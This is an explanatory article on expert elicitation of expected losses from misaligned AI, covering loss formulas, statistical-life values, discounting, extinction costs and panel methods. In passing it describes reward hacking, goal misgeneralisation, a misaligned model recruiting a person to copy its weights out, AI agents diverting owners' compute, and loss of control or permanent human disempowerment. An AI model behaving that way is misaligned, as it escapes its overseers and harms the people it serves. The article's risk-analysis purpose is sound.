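# Asking experts how much misaligned advanced AI could cost: methods, disagreement and the heavy tail

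## What an expected loss from misaligned AI is

The expected loss from misaligned AI is the average harm that AI systems with unintended goals might cause over some period, with each possible amount of harm, including none, weighted by its probability. A government deciding what to spend on prevention, an insurer setting a premium or a developer weighing a release could compare this figure with the cost of avoiding the harm. Nobody can calculate it from records of past damage, so researchers use expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probability judgements from people with relevant knowledge. Most surveys so far have asked only for the probability of harm above some threshold, and modellers have estimated the monetary cost of particular scenarios. No published study seems to give a full distribution of money or welfare losses from misalignment itself.

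### The AI, its goals and the harm

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society on the scale of the industrial revolution. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, gave an early and widely cited version of this definition, then added a more detailed one because he thought the first left too much to judgement. Under the detailed version, a system qualifies if it could do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a transition. It also qualifies if it could perform, at roughly the cost of human labour, the tasks that accounted for most full-time jobs or more than half of world wages in 2016. AI-centred technology such as surveillance or autonomous weapons also counts if it drives the transition itself. Karnofsky conceded that neither version strictly implies the other. *The Transformative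 Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) compared four definitions and found all of them somewhat ambiguous, and Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, reported that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it. This is a practical problem for surveys because an expert who pictures cheap office automation and one who pictures machines replacing scientists will estimate losses from different things.

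Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, names two ways it can arise during development. One is reward hacking, where a model finds a shortcut that scores well on a test without doing the task. The other is goal misgeneralisation, where a model learns a goal that fitted its training and keeps pursuing it in situations where it no longer fits. Misalignment makes more likely a severe outcome that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. According to the report, some experts find such scenarios implausible, while others think they could result in human extinction.

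A loss is the harm from an event or over a period, measured in money or in a stated unit of welfare (putting a money value on deaths is a separate problem). Losses from misaligned AI range from the computing time a coding agent wastes on gaming its tests to human extinction.

### Two formulas and a small example

Write *L* for the loss over the period and *p* for the probability that a damaging event happens. If there is no loss without the event, then

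$$E[L] = p \times E[L \mid \text{event}]$$

The second factor is the mean loss given the event, which averages over all the ways the event might go. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, uses a simplified economic model in which a common loss strikes with some probability and destroys a fraction of people's income, so the expected loss is the probability times that fraction. Pinter asked four large language models, not human experts, about these parameters. One set of answers implied a probability of about 0.2% and a loss of 10% of income, for an expected loss of about 0.02% of income.

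Where damaging events can recur, the expected number of events replaces *p*. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) use a model from insurance in which events arrive at random, each causes a loss drawn from the same distribution, and the total is the sum of those losses. They call the model simplistic. It might suit outages caused by AI agents, but it is a poor fit for a loss of control that ends business as usual, because that event would not recur.

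The other formula needs one more term. The exceedance probability is the probability that the loss is larger than a stated amount *x*. For losses that cannot be negative,

$$E[L] = \int_0^\infty P(L > x)\,dx$$

The expected loss from misaligned AI is the area under a curve that shows, for each size of loss, the probability that the actual loss is larger. This is because each dollar of damage counts only if the total reaches it, so the hundred-billionth dollar adds one dollar times the probability that the damage reaches $100 billion. An expert who states a few points on the curve has supplied much of the information needed to calculate the area, but not the part of the curve beyond the last point.

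Suppose an expert holds the following view of some period.

| Loss | Probability | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | $0 |
| $100 billion | 9% | $9 billion |
| $10 trillion | 1% | $100 billion |

Both formulas give an expected loss of $109 billion. The first multiplies the event's 10% probability by the mean loss if it happens, $1.09 trillion. The second adds the areas under two parts of the curve: 10% of the first $100 billion, or $10 billion, and 1% of the next $9.9 trillion, or $99 billion.

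The median tells a different story. A quantile is the value below which a stated share of the probability lies, and the median is the 50% quantile. Here it is zero, and the 95% quantile is only $100 billion. So a person who says that probably nothing will happen and a person who says that the expected loss exceeds a hundred billion dollars may hold exactly the same view. If the expert moves one percentage point from "none" to the worst outcome, the mean rises to $209 billion while the median and the 95% quantile stay where they were. (Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed when its extreme values stay likely enough to contribute much or most of the average.)

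### Why a probability of catastrophe is not enough

Public argument about AI often comes down to a single probability of catastrophe, which is one point on the exceedance curve described above and doesn't show how large the loss could be beyond that point. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously over several rounds, see each other's answers and reasons, and may revise their own. The panel's mean probability of catastrophic harm from AI misalignment over five years was 9%, assuming that organisations and governments take pragmatic, cost-effective precautions. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial loss.

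In financial terms alone, a 9% chance of a catastrophe costing just over $100 billion adds about $9 billion to the expected loss, while the same chance of one costing $10 trillion adds $900 billion. The survey's top band includes both amounts and has no upper limit, so the 9% is consistent with expected losses that differ by a factor of 100 or more. The 9% also excludes harm below the threshold, and smaller losses could be frequent enough to matter.

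A spread of possible losses is also different from uncertainty about their average, and readers need to know which of the two an interval around an AI loss describes. Someone who will lose a million dollars if a fair coin lands heads knows that the expected loss is exactly half a million, but the actual loss will be either a million or nothing. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) produces a distribution of the expected annual harm worldwide. This distribution reflects the assessors' uncertainty about the average, and the actual loss in a given year could fall well outside it. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) likewise treats its experts' confidence intervals as uncertainty about the right value of a parameter, not as natural variation in that parameter.

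### What a question has to fix

Experts who agree about the world can still give different figures if they have to define the question's terms themselves. The question should specify at least the following.

- Over what time? Saeri and colleagues used five years, Pinter one. A constant 2% a year comes to nearly 10% over five years, though a constant rate is a poor assumption while AI capabilities keep changing. The question should also say whether the horizon applies to the event or to the harm, because a disaster in the fifth year could depress incomes for decades.
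- Does the answer assume that transformative AI arrives? An expert might put the expected loss at $1 trillion if it does and the chance of arrival within the horizon at 20%. The unconditional figure is then $200 billion, plus whatever misaligned systems cost in the other 80% of cases.
- Whose losses? A developer that counts only damage to itself will report far less than a government counting damage to everyone. In Pinter's model this gap drives part of the result: investors take the economy-wide risk as given and ignore what their own investment adds to it. Saeri and colleagues covered ten areas of harm, from physical injury to democratic norms, but did not directly include harm to animals or to AI systems.
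- Gross or net of benefits? If AI adds $3 trillion to output in a year and misaligned systems destroy $1 trillion, the gross loss is $1 trillion and the net result is a gain of $2 trillion. Net losses can be negative, and then the area formula needs a second term for the gains.
- Compared with what? One baseline is a world without the AI, another is the same AI working as intended. Pinter's AI agents divert some computing capacity from the work their owners wanted. Against the second baseline that is a loss even in a year without any catastrophe; against the first, the owners may still be better off.
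- Under which safeguards? With no new AI-specific precautions, the Delphi panel's probability for misalignment was about 17%, against 9% with pragmatic ones. Saeri and colleagues kept the descriptions of both scenarios short on purpose and admit that experts may have imagined different policies. Pinter's prompts told the language models to hold capability and controls fixed.

The last thing to settle is how much of a mixed event belongs to misalignment, and it is harder than the rest.

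### Which harms count as misalignment

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the dangers of advanced AI by who or what is at fault. In misuse, a user directs the system to do harm. In misalignment, the system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend, with "knowingly" read very broadly. A mistake is harm that the system did not foresee, as when an AI agent running a power grid burns out a line because it does not know the line needs maintenance. Structural risks arise from the interaction of many people, organisations and AI systems, where changing just one of them would not have prevented the harm.

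Other definitions are broader. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts goals that conflict with the intentions of developers, users or society more broadly, so it could class a system that faithfully serves its developer at the public's expense as misaligned, while Shah and colleagues could class it as aligned. *Unmitigated?* adds conflict with ethical standards, and quotes a document in which IBM lists the use of AI agents beyond their intended purpose among misaligned actions. Much of that use would count as misuse under the stricter scheme. If a survey asks experts about "misalignment" without defining it, they will answer with different definitions in mind.

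Even under a fixed definition, some events involve both misalignment and misuse. Shah and colleagues say that their risk areas overlap, and give the example of a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help it copy its own weights (the numbers that make up the model) out of the developer's custody. If such an event cost $500 billion and would have failed without either the person or the model, a rule that assigns to misalignment whatever harm an aligned model would have avoided would assign it the full $500 billion. The same rule would also assign $500 billion to misuse, so adding the two categories would give $1 trillion, twice the actual loss. Splitting the loss between them corrects the total, but no fact about the event determines the shares. The original rule is better for deciding how much to spend on alignment, because it measures what alignment would have saved, but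 it is wrong for adding up the risks of AI as a whole.

The Delphi study has this problem. Its 24 categories include both misalignment and "dangerous capabilities", and the latter covers mass harm through misuse, misalignment or accident. The panel put dangerous capabilities at 12% even with precautions, and some of that 12% belongs with the 9% for misalignment. We can't tell how much from the answers, and Saeri and colleagues did not assess the probability that several catastrophes would happen together.

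### Why anyone asks experts

For most hazards, analysts start from records of past events. Carpenter and colleagues give the example of liver damage from new drugs. Doctors know what the injury is and what follows from it, and mainly need to learn how often a given drug causes it. With the most advanced AI, both the events and their costs are uncertain. The paper divides possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined and those that nobody has thought of yet. It uses the term "Lucretius problem" for the habit of inferring future risks only from past experience.

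The record of losses from misaligned AI is short, and those losses are small compared with the ones in question. Pinter cites the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as a case of one firm's AI agents imposing costs on other firms. OpenAI released a technical report on the incident in August 2026. An attack on a single company is almost no help in estimating losses in the trillions.

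*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* uses expert judgement to get from measured AI capabilities to estimates of risk, because direct studies are costly and sometimes infeasible. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* cites the nuclear power industry as a precedent. The comparison is imperfect, since a reactor's pumps and valves have their own failure records and a misaligned AI system has no obvious equivalent. Saeri and colleagues found more disagreement over misalignment than over risks with precedents, such as cybercrime. They warn that without historical base rates, it is especially hard to calibrate such probabilities, meaning to match them to how often the events actually happen.

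## Putting deaths, lost output and lost futures into one unit

Suppose a misaligned system disrupts hospitals and payment networks in several countries for a week. Ten thousand people die, the affected economies produce $30 billion less than they would have, and insurers pay out $5 billion. An expert could truthfully report a loss of $5 billion or $30 billion. Valuing each death at $10 million adds $100 billion to the lost output, for a total of $130 billion. The insurance payments are not added because they cover part of the lost output. The largest figure is 26 times the smallest, though all three describe the same week. For human extinction, the gap between units is many orders of magnitude.

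### Financial loss and lost output

Direct financial loss, such as stolen money or repair costs, is the easiest to observe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which presents results from a panel of AI experts and other forecasters, cites one such series, in which the FBI reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025. That total excludes non-financial harm and the losses of victims who never contacted the FBI. Insured loss is narrower still because it includes only what policies cover, but it is the figure an insurer needs to set a premium.

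Lost output covers the whole economy. The April edition of the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) put world output at $118.2 trillion in 2025 and projected $126.3 trillion for 2026, both at market exchange rates. The World Bank's figure for 2025, in FRED's *Gross Domestic Product for World* (2026), is $118.35 trillion. At purchasing power parity, which corrects for lower prices in poorer countries, the IMF's 2026 projection is $222.8 trillion. So "a tenth of world output" in 2026 could mean $13 trillion or $22 trillion, depending on the measure.

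These are amounts per year, and a disaster can depress output for much longer than a year. To add up losses from different years, economists discount them, which means shrinking each future amount by a fixed percentage for every year of delay. A constant annual loss that never ends has a discounted total equal to the annual amount divided by the discount rate. A permanent 10% cut in 2026 output costs $12.6 trillion a year, or about $420 trillion in total at a 3% discount rate and $180 trillion at 7%.

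A death lowers economic output only by the work the person would have done, so the death of a retired person barely lowers it. If a disaster killed half of humanity and halved production, output per head would not change.

### The value of a statistical life

Governments usually price deaths with the value of a statistical life, which is what people will pay for small cuts in their risk of death, scaled up to one expected death avoided. *Mortality Risk Valuation*, a guide from the US Environmental Protection Agency, gives the example of 100,000 people who would each pay $100 on average to lower their own chance of dying over the next year by 1 in 100,000. Across the group, there would be one fewer death on average and the payments would total $10 million, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. Economists estimate what people would pay from their behaviour, such as their spending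 on smoke detectors or car safety options, or from surveys.

Current official US figures for the value of a statistical life are somewhat higher than the example. The health department's *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026) gives a central value of $14.1 million for 2026, with a range from $6.6 million to $21.5 million. The transportation department's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (DOT, 2021; values updated March 2026) gives $14.2 million for a 2025 base year.

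The world average is much lower. The OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly rich countries, has run what it describes as the largest statistical synthesis of these estimates so far. Its *Mortality Risk Valuation in Policy Assessment* collected more than 4,000 estimates from 277 studies in 49 countries and based its values on the roughly 2,400 from 2009 onwards. Its results chapter, *Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis*, puts the value at $8.5 million for the United States, $7.1 million for OECD members and $2.7 million for the world, in 2022 dollars. Most of the gap comes from income, since people with less money can spend less on safety. By default the OECD recommends a different value for each country, but it accepts that a single value may suit policies that affect many countries.

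A million deaths in a global AI disaster would cost $8.5 trillion at the American value and $2.7 trillion at the world average. With each country's own value, the total is lower if the victims lived in poorer countries. These values measure what people would pay to reduce their risk of death, so they don't show that a poor person's death is a smaller loss. An analyst who treats them as measures of welfare is adding an ethical assumption.

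Age raises a similar problem. Kearsley also derives a value per year of life by dividing the central value by the discounted years that an average 40-year-old has left. The result is $611,000 at a 3% discount rate and $1.03 million at 7%, because a higher rate leaves fewer discounted years to divide by. On this measure, a failure that kills mostly elderly hospital patients costs less than one that kills the same number of schoolchildren. The OECD advises against adjusting for age because robust evidence is lacking. When the US Consumer Product Safety Commission proposed using twice the adult value for children, the economist W. Kip Viscusi objected that there was "no sound rationale" for it (Federal Register, 2026).

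OHE's *Two numbers, one decision* reports that two standard methods can give values an order of magnitude apart for the same deaths. The methods are the value of a statistical life and the social cost of carbon, the standard money measure of climate damage.

### Extinction as eight billion deaths

Eight billion lives valued at $10 million each come to $80 quadrillion (a quadrillion is a thousand trillion), more than 600 times the world output projected for 2026. The total would be between $53 quadrillion and $172 quadrillion using the health department's range, and about $22 quadrillion using the OECD's world average.

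This kind of calculation predates the debate about AI. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a law article about attempts to stop a particle collider that some people feared would destroy the Earth, valued six billion lives at $5 million each, for a total of $30 quadrillion. The legal scholar and judge Richard Posner had earlier adjusted the value of a life for the probability of the risk. The article removed his adjustment, arguing that a life is worth the same however likely its loss. But it also observed that the amount people will pay to avoid a risk does not seem to rise in proportion to the risk. This casts doubt on the $80 quadrillion figure, because the value of a statistical life is calculated from such payments.

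A person with $1 million to spend over the rest of their life might pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of death. If payment rose in proportion to risk, they would pay $10,000 to remove a 1-in-1,000 risk, all their money to remove a 1-in-10 risk, and $10 million to escape certain death. They can't pay more than they have, so at some point their payments must rise more slowly than the risk. The compensation people would demand for accepting a risk can be close to what they would pay to remove it when the risk is small. But that compensation rises faster than the risk, and there may be no sum large enough to make someone accept certain death.

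The EPA says that its regulations typically cut risks by up to 1 in 1,000 a year, and that the value of a statistical life is not what anyone would pay to prevent the certain death of a particular person.

The $80 quadrillion figure is still useful as a price per unit of small risk. If the chance of extinction this year is 1 in 10,000, each person faces a risk of the size that people do trade against money. At $10 million per statistical life, each person's risk is worth $1,000 and everyone's together is worth $8 trillion, which equals $80 quadrillion multiplied by the probability. At a 10% chance, the same rule implies $1 million per person, while world output per head is around $15,600 a year. The formula *p* × *E*[*L* | event] treats the loss given the event as fixed, but in this unit the loss is not fixed once *p* becomes large.

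Universal death raises a second difficulty, which remains even when the probability is tiny. People who pay for a smoke detector assume that if they die, the rest of the world will carry on, including their children. EPA notes that in many studies people will pay more for a measure that also protects others, and a value based on private risks leaves out that extra amount. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), which models how the prospect of death affects people's patience, notes that people who care about more than themselves can partly hedge against their own death by having children, but not against extinction. On this reasoning, eight billion times the value of one life is too low, even before counting the people who would have been born later.

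### Measuring the loss as a share of consumption

Economists can avoid implausible dollar totals by expressing a disaster's harm as the permanent percentage cut in consumption that would leave people equally badly off. A disaster that permanently halved everyone's consumption and did nothing else would count as a 50% loss.

Extinction requires one more assumption, because the analyst has to say how good being alive is compared with not existing. Suppose that each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's welfare, and write *c* for consumption and *c*₀ for the level at which life is only just worth living. If consumption stays constant, certain and immediate extinction is then equivalent to giving up the share

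$$1 - \frac{c_0}{c}$$

With *c* at $15,600 a year and *c*₀ at $1,000, this is about 94%. A loss that large would leave people with only the bare minimum, at which life is valued the same as death. Under the same assumptions, a 10% chance of extinction is equivalent to a loss of about 24%. The discount rate cancels out of both results, but both depend on the $1,000, which is a guess that can't be inferred from market prices.

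The prospect of growth increases the estimated loss from extinction. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) compares extinction risk with an indefinite, prosperous life in a world transformed by AI, and finds that removing a 10% risk of immediate extinction is worth at least 70% of yearly consumption. That result assumes, as above, that every doubling of consumption is worth the same. If each doubling is worth less than the last, the model's planner would either not build transformative AI or give up almost all consumption to avoid the risk.

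Measuring losses as a share of consumption works well for comparing extinction with a slow economic decline, but it does not show who bears them. A 10% global loss could mean that everyone becomes slightly poorer or that one region collapses.

### People who would have been born

The totals so far cover only people alive today. Extinction would also prevent all later births, and whether that is a loss depends on ethics as well as economics. One view is that people who never exist are not deprived of anything, so their absence is not a loss. Another is that a good life that never happens is a loss of the same kind as a good life cut short.

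Those who take the second view must assume a future population and a discount rate. If the population stays at eight billion and people live for 80 years, there are 100 million births a year. If each future life counts for $10 million, each year of births adds $1 quadrillion before discounting. At a 3% discount rate, all future births, continuing forever, are worth $33 quadrillion, less than half the value of the people alive now. Without discounting, the first thousand years of births alone add $1,000 quadrillion.

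| Convention | Assumptions | Cost of human extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Insured loss | Nobody is left to claim or to pay | $0 |
| One year of world output | 2026 projection | $126 trillion |
| All future output | 3% discount rate, no growth | $4.2 quadrillion |
| All future output | 3% discount rate, 2% growth | $12.6 quadrillion |
| Present lives | $2.7 million each | $22 quadrillion |
| Present lives | $10 million each | $80 quadrillion |
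| Present and future lives | $10 million each, 3% discount rate | $113 quadrillion |
| Present and future lives | $10 million each, 1% discount rate | $180 quadrillion |
| Present and future lives | $10 million each, no discounting, 1,000 years | $1.1 quintillion |
| Present and future lives | $10 million each, no discounting, 1 million years | $1 sextillion |

The last row is about eight million times one year of output, and it assumes that humanity stays on Earth and never grows. *The Black Hole Case* also included an undiscounted version, which multiplied $129,000 per year of life by six billion people and by the number of years the Earth has left. Each year adds $774 trillion.

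The total is even more sensitive to the discount rate when the value of life grows over time. As people become richer they will pay more for safety, so Kearsley raises the value of a statistical life by 1.117% a year. Pega, Momen and colleagues (2021), in *Valuing reductions in the risk of death in benefit–cost analyses*, project that the world average will rise from 3.76 million international dollars in 2024 to 9.77 million in 2100, or about 1.3% a year. Subtracting 1.1% growth from a 3% discount rate leaves 1.9%, which raises the value of future births from about $33 quadrillion to about $53 quadrillion. If the value of life grew as fast as the discount rate, the two would cancel and the total would have no limit.

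Many philosophers see no reason to value a life less merely because it comes later, but they can still accept that later lives are less certain to happen. In *The Paradox of Doom*, the risk of extinction makes people more impatient in every scenario. A constant 0.1% chance of extinction each year would leave humanity 1,000 more years on average, so the total would be finite even without any other discounting, at roughly the $1.1 quintillion in the table. An analyst of AI risk can easily count the same danger twice here. The discount rate may include the risk of asteroids, and even of later AI disasters, but it has to leave out the risk of the event whose cost the analyst is calculating.

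An economist who discounts at 3% and a philosopher who does not discount could agree on the probability of every outcome and still report expected losses that differ by a factor of thousands. If both give only a single dollar figure in a survey, readers cannot tell that they disagree about discounting rather than about AI.

### Losses that have no price

Many people would regard permanent disempowerment as one of the worst things that misaligned AI could do, even if nobody died and everyone was comfortable. If AI systems gradually took over government and business in this way and people could never get control back, insurers would pay nothing, and multiplying deaths by the value of a statistical life would give zero. Output might even grow faster than before, so measured by consumption alone, people would have gained.

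One way to price it is to borrow from health economics, which rates a year of illness as a fraction of a year of full health. At $10 million per life and a 3% discount rate, Kearsley's method gives about $433,000 per year of life. If living under such a regime made each year 10% worse for eight billion people, the loss would be about $346 trillion a year, nearly three times world output. The 10% is invented. The health scales cover health-related quality of life and include no rating for having no say in the future.

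Another approach is to ask how many deaths would be as bad as a given outcome. The severity scale in Saeri and colleagues' Delphi study listed "authoritarian lock-in" as a catastrophic outcome, alongside more than a million deaths, but they concede in a footnote that lock-in might be closer in severity to more than 100 million deaths. At $10 million per death, that change would raise the minimum loss from $10 trillion to $1 quadrillion.

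Analysts can also decline to put a price on a harm, but it then tends to drop out of the total. A recent American example involves air pollution, whose effects are far better understood than those of advanced AI. In January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency announced that it would stop putting money values on certain health effects of ozone and fine particles, citing uncertainty about the estimates. The Regulatory Review's *Valuing and Devaluing Regulatory Benefits* (2026) points out that the agency had in effect valued these at zero in its analysis. For disempowerment, it would be more honest to state the probability and describe the harm in words on a separate line than to enter a zero or an invented price.

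### Exchange rates inside survey questions

Surveys that ask only about a threshold can still have these problems, because the threshold often combines deaths and money. The Delphi study's threshold of a million deaths or $100 billion implicitly equates one death with $100,000. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about an event causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, which implies $2 billion per death. The second figure is 20,000 times the first, and official values of a statistical life lie between them.

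Neither survey claims that the two sides are equal. "Or" means only that crossing either line is enough, and Saeri and colleagues say that the anchors at a given level may not be equivalent. Their lower bands would imply other rates again. "Substantial" harm runs from 1 to 99 casualties, or from $1 million to $100 million, which is about $1 million per casualty. The "severe" band ends at a million deaths or $10 billion, which is $10,000 per death. (As the paper summarises them, the bands also leave financial losses between $10 billion and $100 billion without a category.)

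The problem arises when someone converts the answers into expected losses. Suppose an expert gives a 1% probability to harm above the Delphi study's threshold. Counting that harm at its financial minimum adds $1 billion to the expected loss. If the expert was picturing a million deaths, the same 1% adds $100 billion at $10 million per death. With the other survey's threshold, the error is reversed. There, 1% of $100 billion is still $1 billion, but 1% of 50 deaths is worth only $5 million. The answer doesn't specify whether the expert had deaths or financial harm in mind, so whoever does the conversion has to choose, and thereby imposes an exchange rate that no respondent agreed to.

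A threshold in a single unit avoids a hidden conversion rate between kinds of harm, but it excludes some kinds of harm. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked about a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. That would be at least 800 million deaths, a loss of $8 quadrillion or more at $10 million per death. The threshold would exclude permanent disempowerment without deaths and an economic collapse that nearly everyone survived.

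## How experts are asked for a loss distribution

Few people can average over every possible outcome in their heads, so researchers rarely ask experts directly for an expected loss. Instead, they ask for several points on the exceedance curve, fit a curve to those points and calculate the expected loss from it. The procedure predates the debate about AI, and most of what researchers know about its errors comes from other fields.

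### From choosing experts to checking the curve

No single profession covers the whole question of losses from misaligned AI. Machine-learning researchers know how the systems behave, but economists know more about how a disruption turns into lost output. In *The Social Cost of Carbon Revisited*, Pindyck (2018) chose experts on climate damage by publication record and wrote to 6,833 researchers whose work was highly cited. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. A large panel shows how widely opinions vary, while a small one leaves time for experts to explain their reasoning.

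The organisers then train the experts on questions with known answers. The experts usually find that the truth falls outside their ranges more often than they expected. They also receive an evidence dossier, which the blog Healthcare Economist describes as a single document containing the most relevant existing evidence. Without one, two experts may disagree only because one of them missed a report.

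Once the organisers have settled the question's wording, each expert answers alone, so that nobody follows the most senior person in the room. In the cybersecurity study, experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two. They also wrote down their reasons. One attack scenario required 50 such answers from each expert in each round. To reduce the work, the team left out steps that already had at least an 85% chance of success.

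Next, in the feedback stage, the nine experts discussed their answers in an online workshop led by superforecasters, generalist forecasters with a record of high accuracy, and then answered again in private. An expert whose second answer is closer to the group's may have learned something or may just have given in, and the written reasons help to tell which.

Analysts then fit a curve to the expert's answers. Suppose an expert gives a 5% chance to losses above $1 trillion and a 2% chance to losses above $10 trillion. If the probability keeps falling by the same proportion with each tenfold increase in loss, the chance of exceeding $100 trillion is 0.8%. A lognormal curve, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, gives 0.7% when it passes through the same two points. The cybersecurity team used curves with a fixed maximum for quantities such as the damage per attack. A fixed maximum may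 suit an attack on one company, but for misalignment it could exclude the worst cases by assumption.

Last, the analyst shows the expert what the curve implies at points where the expert gave no estimate. An expert who thinks most disasters costing more than $10 trillion would end in human extinction may find 0.8% too low and raise it to 1%. If the expert rejects the curve, the analyst should fit a different one.

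Organisers can also get a misleading estimate if they ask about an event's probability and its cost separately. Suppose two futures are equally likely. In one, weak AI has a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion loss, and in the other, powerful AI has a 9% chance of causing a $9 trillion loss. The expected loss is $410 billion, but multiplying the average probability (5%) by the average cost ($5 trillion) gives only $250 billion. Healthcare Economist warns of this problem when the quantities are correlated, but adds that eliciting them jointly is much more complex.

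### Quantiles or thresholds

In a quantile question, experts estimate the loss for a given probability, as in "What loss has a 5% chance of being exceeded?" In a threshold question, they estimate the probability of exceeding a given loss, as in "What is the chance of a loss above $1 trillion?" Either answer gives one point on the expert's loss distribution, but the two forms tend to lead to different mistakes.

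When asked for quantiles, people tend to start from a best guess and adjust too little, so their ranges are too narrow. Even careful measurement has this problem. Slides from the National Academies reproduce a graph by Henrion and Fischhoff of the recommended values for a physical constant, in which the published confidence intervals did not include today's best value for more than two decades. To get wider ranges, interviewers often ask for the extremes before the best guess, or ask the expert to imagine that the loss turned out even larger and to explain how.

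The usual quantiles are also poorly suited to rare disasters. Many studies collect only the 5%, 50% and 95% points, and a 1% chance of catastrophe doesn't change any of them. A survey on misalignment would need the 99% point and probably the 99.9% point, but few people have any intuition for the difference between the two.

With threshold questions, experts don't have to come up with a dollar figure, but the list of thresholds is a hint. If it stops at $1 trillion, respondents may conclude that the organisers consider larger losses far-fetched. People also tend to spread their probability across whatever bands they see, so splitting the top band into three can raise the total probability of catastrophe. Background text can have a similar effect. Pindyck told respondents in his questionnaire that without new policies the growth of greenhouse gas emissions might fall to about 2% a year, then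 asked for their own estimates. The average was 2.3%. Perhaps the experts agreed with the 2% figure, but we can't rule out from their answers that they anchored on it.

Rounding matters more in the tail than elsewhere. Pindyck cites research showing that people who believe a probability is 12% may report 10%, which makes little difference. Someone who believes the probability of a catastrophe is 0.4% may report zero, which removes it from the distribution, or 1%, which is two and a half times what they believe.

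In older experiments on everyday quantities, people were less overconfident when they gave probabilities for fixed values than when they gave quantiles. This favours thresholds, though nobody knows whether it holds for events as remote as an AI catastrophe. Both kinds of question also produce impossible answers. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) removed 72 of 1,479 online participants because their quantiles were out of order on at least two questions. Some of Pindyck's respondents gave a higher probability of exceeding a larger loss than a smaller one, perhaps because they were giving the probability of each band separately.

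### A question about misalignment losses

A threshold question for misalignment might read as follows.

> Consider events that begin between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2031 in which an AI system pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. Count only harm that the system would not have caused if it had pursued the intended goals. Add up worldwide losses through the end of 2041 in 2026 US dollars, at market exchange rates and without discounting. Include lost output and $10 million for each death, and do not subtract any benefits of AI. Assume that today's safety laws and practices stay in place. Allow for the chance that transformative AI arrives, but do not assume that it will. What is the probability that the total exceeds each of the amounts below?

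| Total loss exceeds | One expert's answers (invented) |
|---|---|
| $1 billion | 60% |
| $10 billion | 30% |
| $100 billion | 12% |
| $1 trillion | 5% |
| $10 trillion | 2% |
| $100 trillion | 1% |

Each threshold is ten times the one before. Equal steps of $10 trillion would put a minor outage and a $9 trillion disaster in the same band.

If the last 1% of the probability is assigned a loss of exactly $100 trillion, the answers put the expected loss between about $1.1 trillion, with every other loss at the bottom of its band, and about $2.4 trillion, with every one at the top. But losses in the last 1% have no upper limit. They add $1 trillion to the expected loss if they barely exceed $100 trillion, and $10 trillion if they average $1 quadrillion. The survey therefore needs either higher thresholds or a separate question about extinction, and in both cases a separate question about permanent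 disempowerment.

An expert who struggles to choose between 1% and 2% can answer in stages. For example, they can estimate the chance that the loss exceeds $10 trillion if it exceeds $1 trillion. If they answer 40%, multiplying that by the 5% chance they already gave for exceeding $1 trillion yields 2%. In the cybersecurity study, experts similarly estimated the probability that each step of an attack would succeed if the previous one had. But an error in an early answer affects every probability calculated from it.

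### Four ways to run a panel

Suppose that after reading the same evidence, one expert puts the chance of losses above $10 trillion at 0.1% and another puts it at 10%. The main elicitation methods would handle this disagreement differently.

In a Delphi study, such as the three-round one by Saeri and colleagues, experts see each other's reasons but not each other's names. Anonymity protects them from pressure but makes it hard for them to question each other. Two experts who start with estimates of 0.1% and 10% may still hold them after the last round, so the analysts need a rule for pooling the answers, as Healthcare Economist notes.

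In the Sheffield framework, SHELF, the experts resolve their disagreement as a group. Developed by Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley, SHELF is a set of documents and software for running an elicitation. Its website says even an untrained facilitator can run one competently by following the instructions carefully. Experts first make their judgments privately, then discuss them with a facilitator and agree on one distribution. The facilitator asks them what an impartial observer would reasonably believe after hearing the whole discussion, so they don't have to abandon their own opinions. The resulting distribution comes with an explanation, but a persuasive speaker can shift it considerably.

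The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate) combines elements of both. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues give instructions for it in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*. Experts answer privately, talk to each other, and then answer privately again, without having to agree. Analysts then combine the second answers mathematically. If our two experts didn't change their answers, a simple average would give about 5%.

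Roger Cooke's classical model gives more weight to experts who did well in a test. Alongside the real question, each expert gives 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for quantities whose true values the analyst knows and the expert doesn't. If the expert is well calibrated, 5% of the true values should fall below the lowest quantile, 45% in each of the two middle intervals, and 5% above the highest. Call these expected shares *p*ᵢ, and call the shares that the expert actually achieves over *N* questions *s*ᵢ. The calibration score is

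$$C = P\left(\chi^2_3 > 2N\sum_{i=1}^{4} s_i \ln\frac{s_i}{p_i}\right)$$

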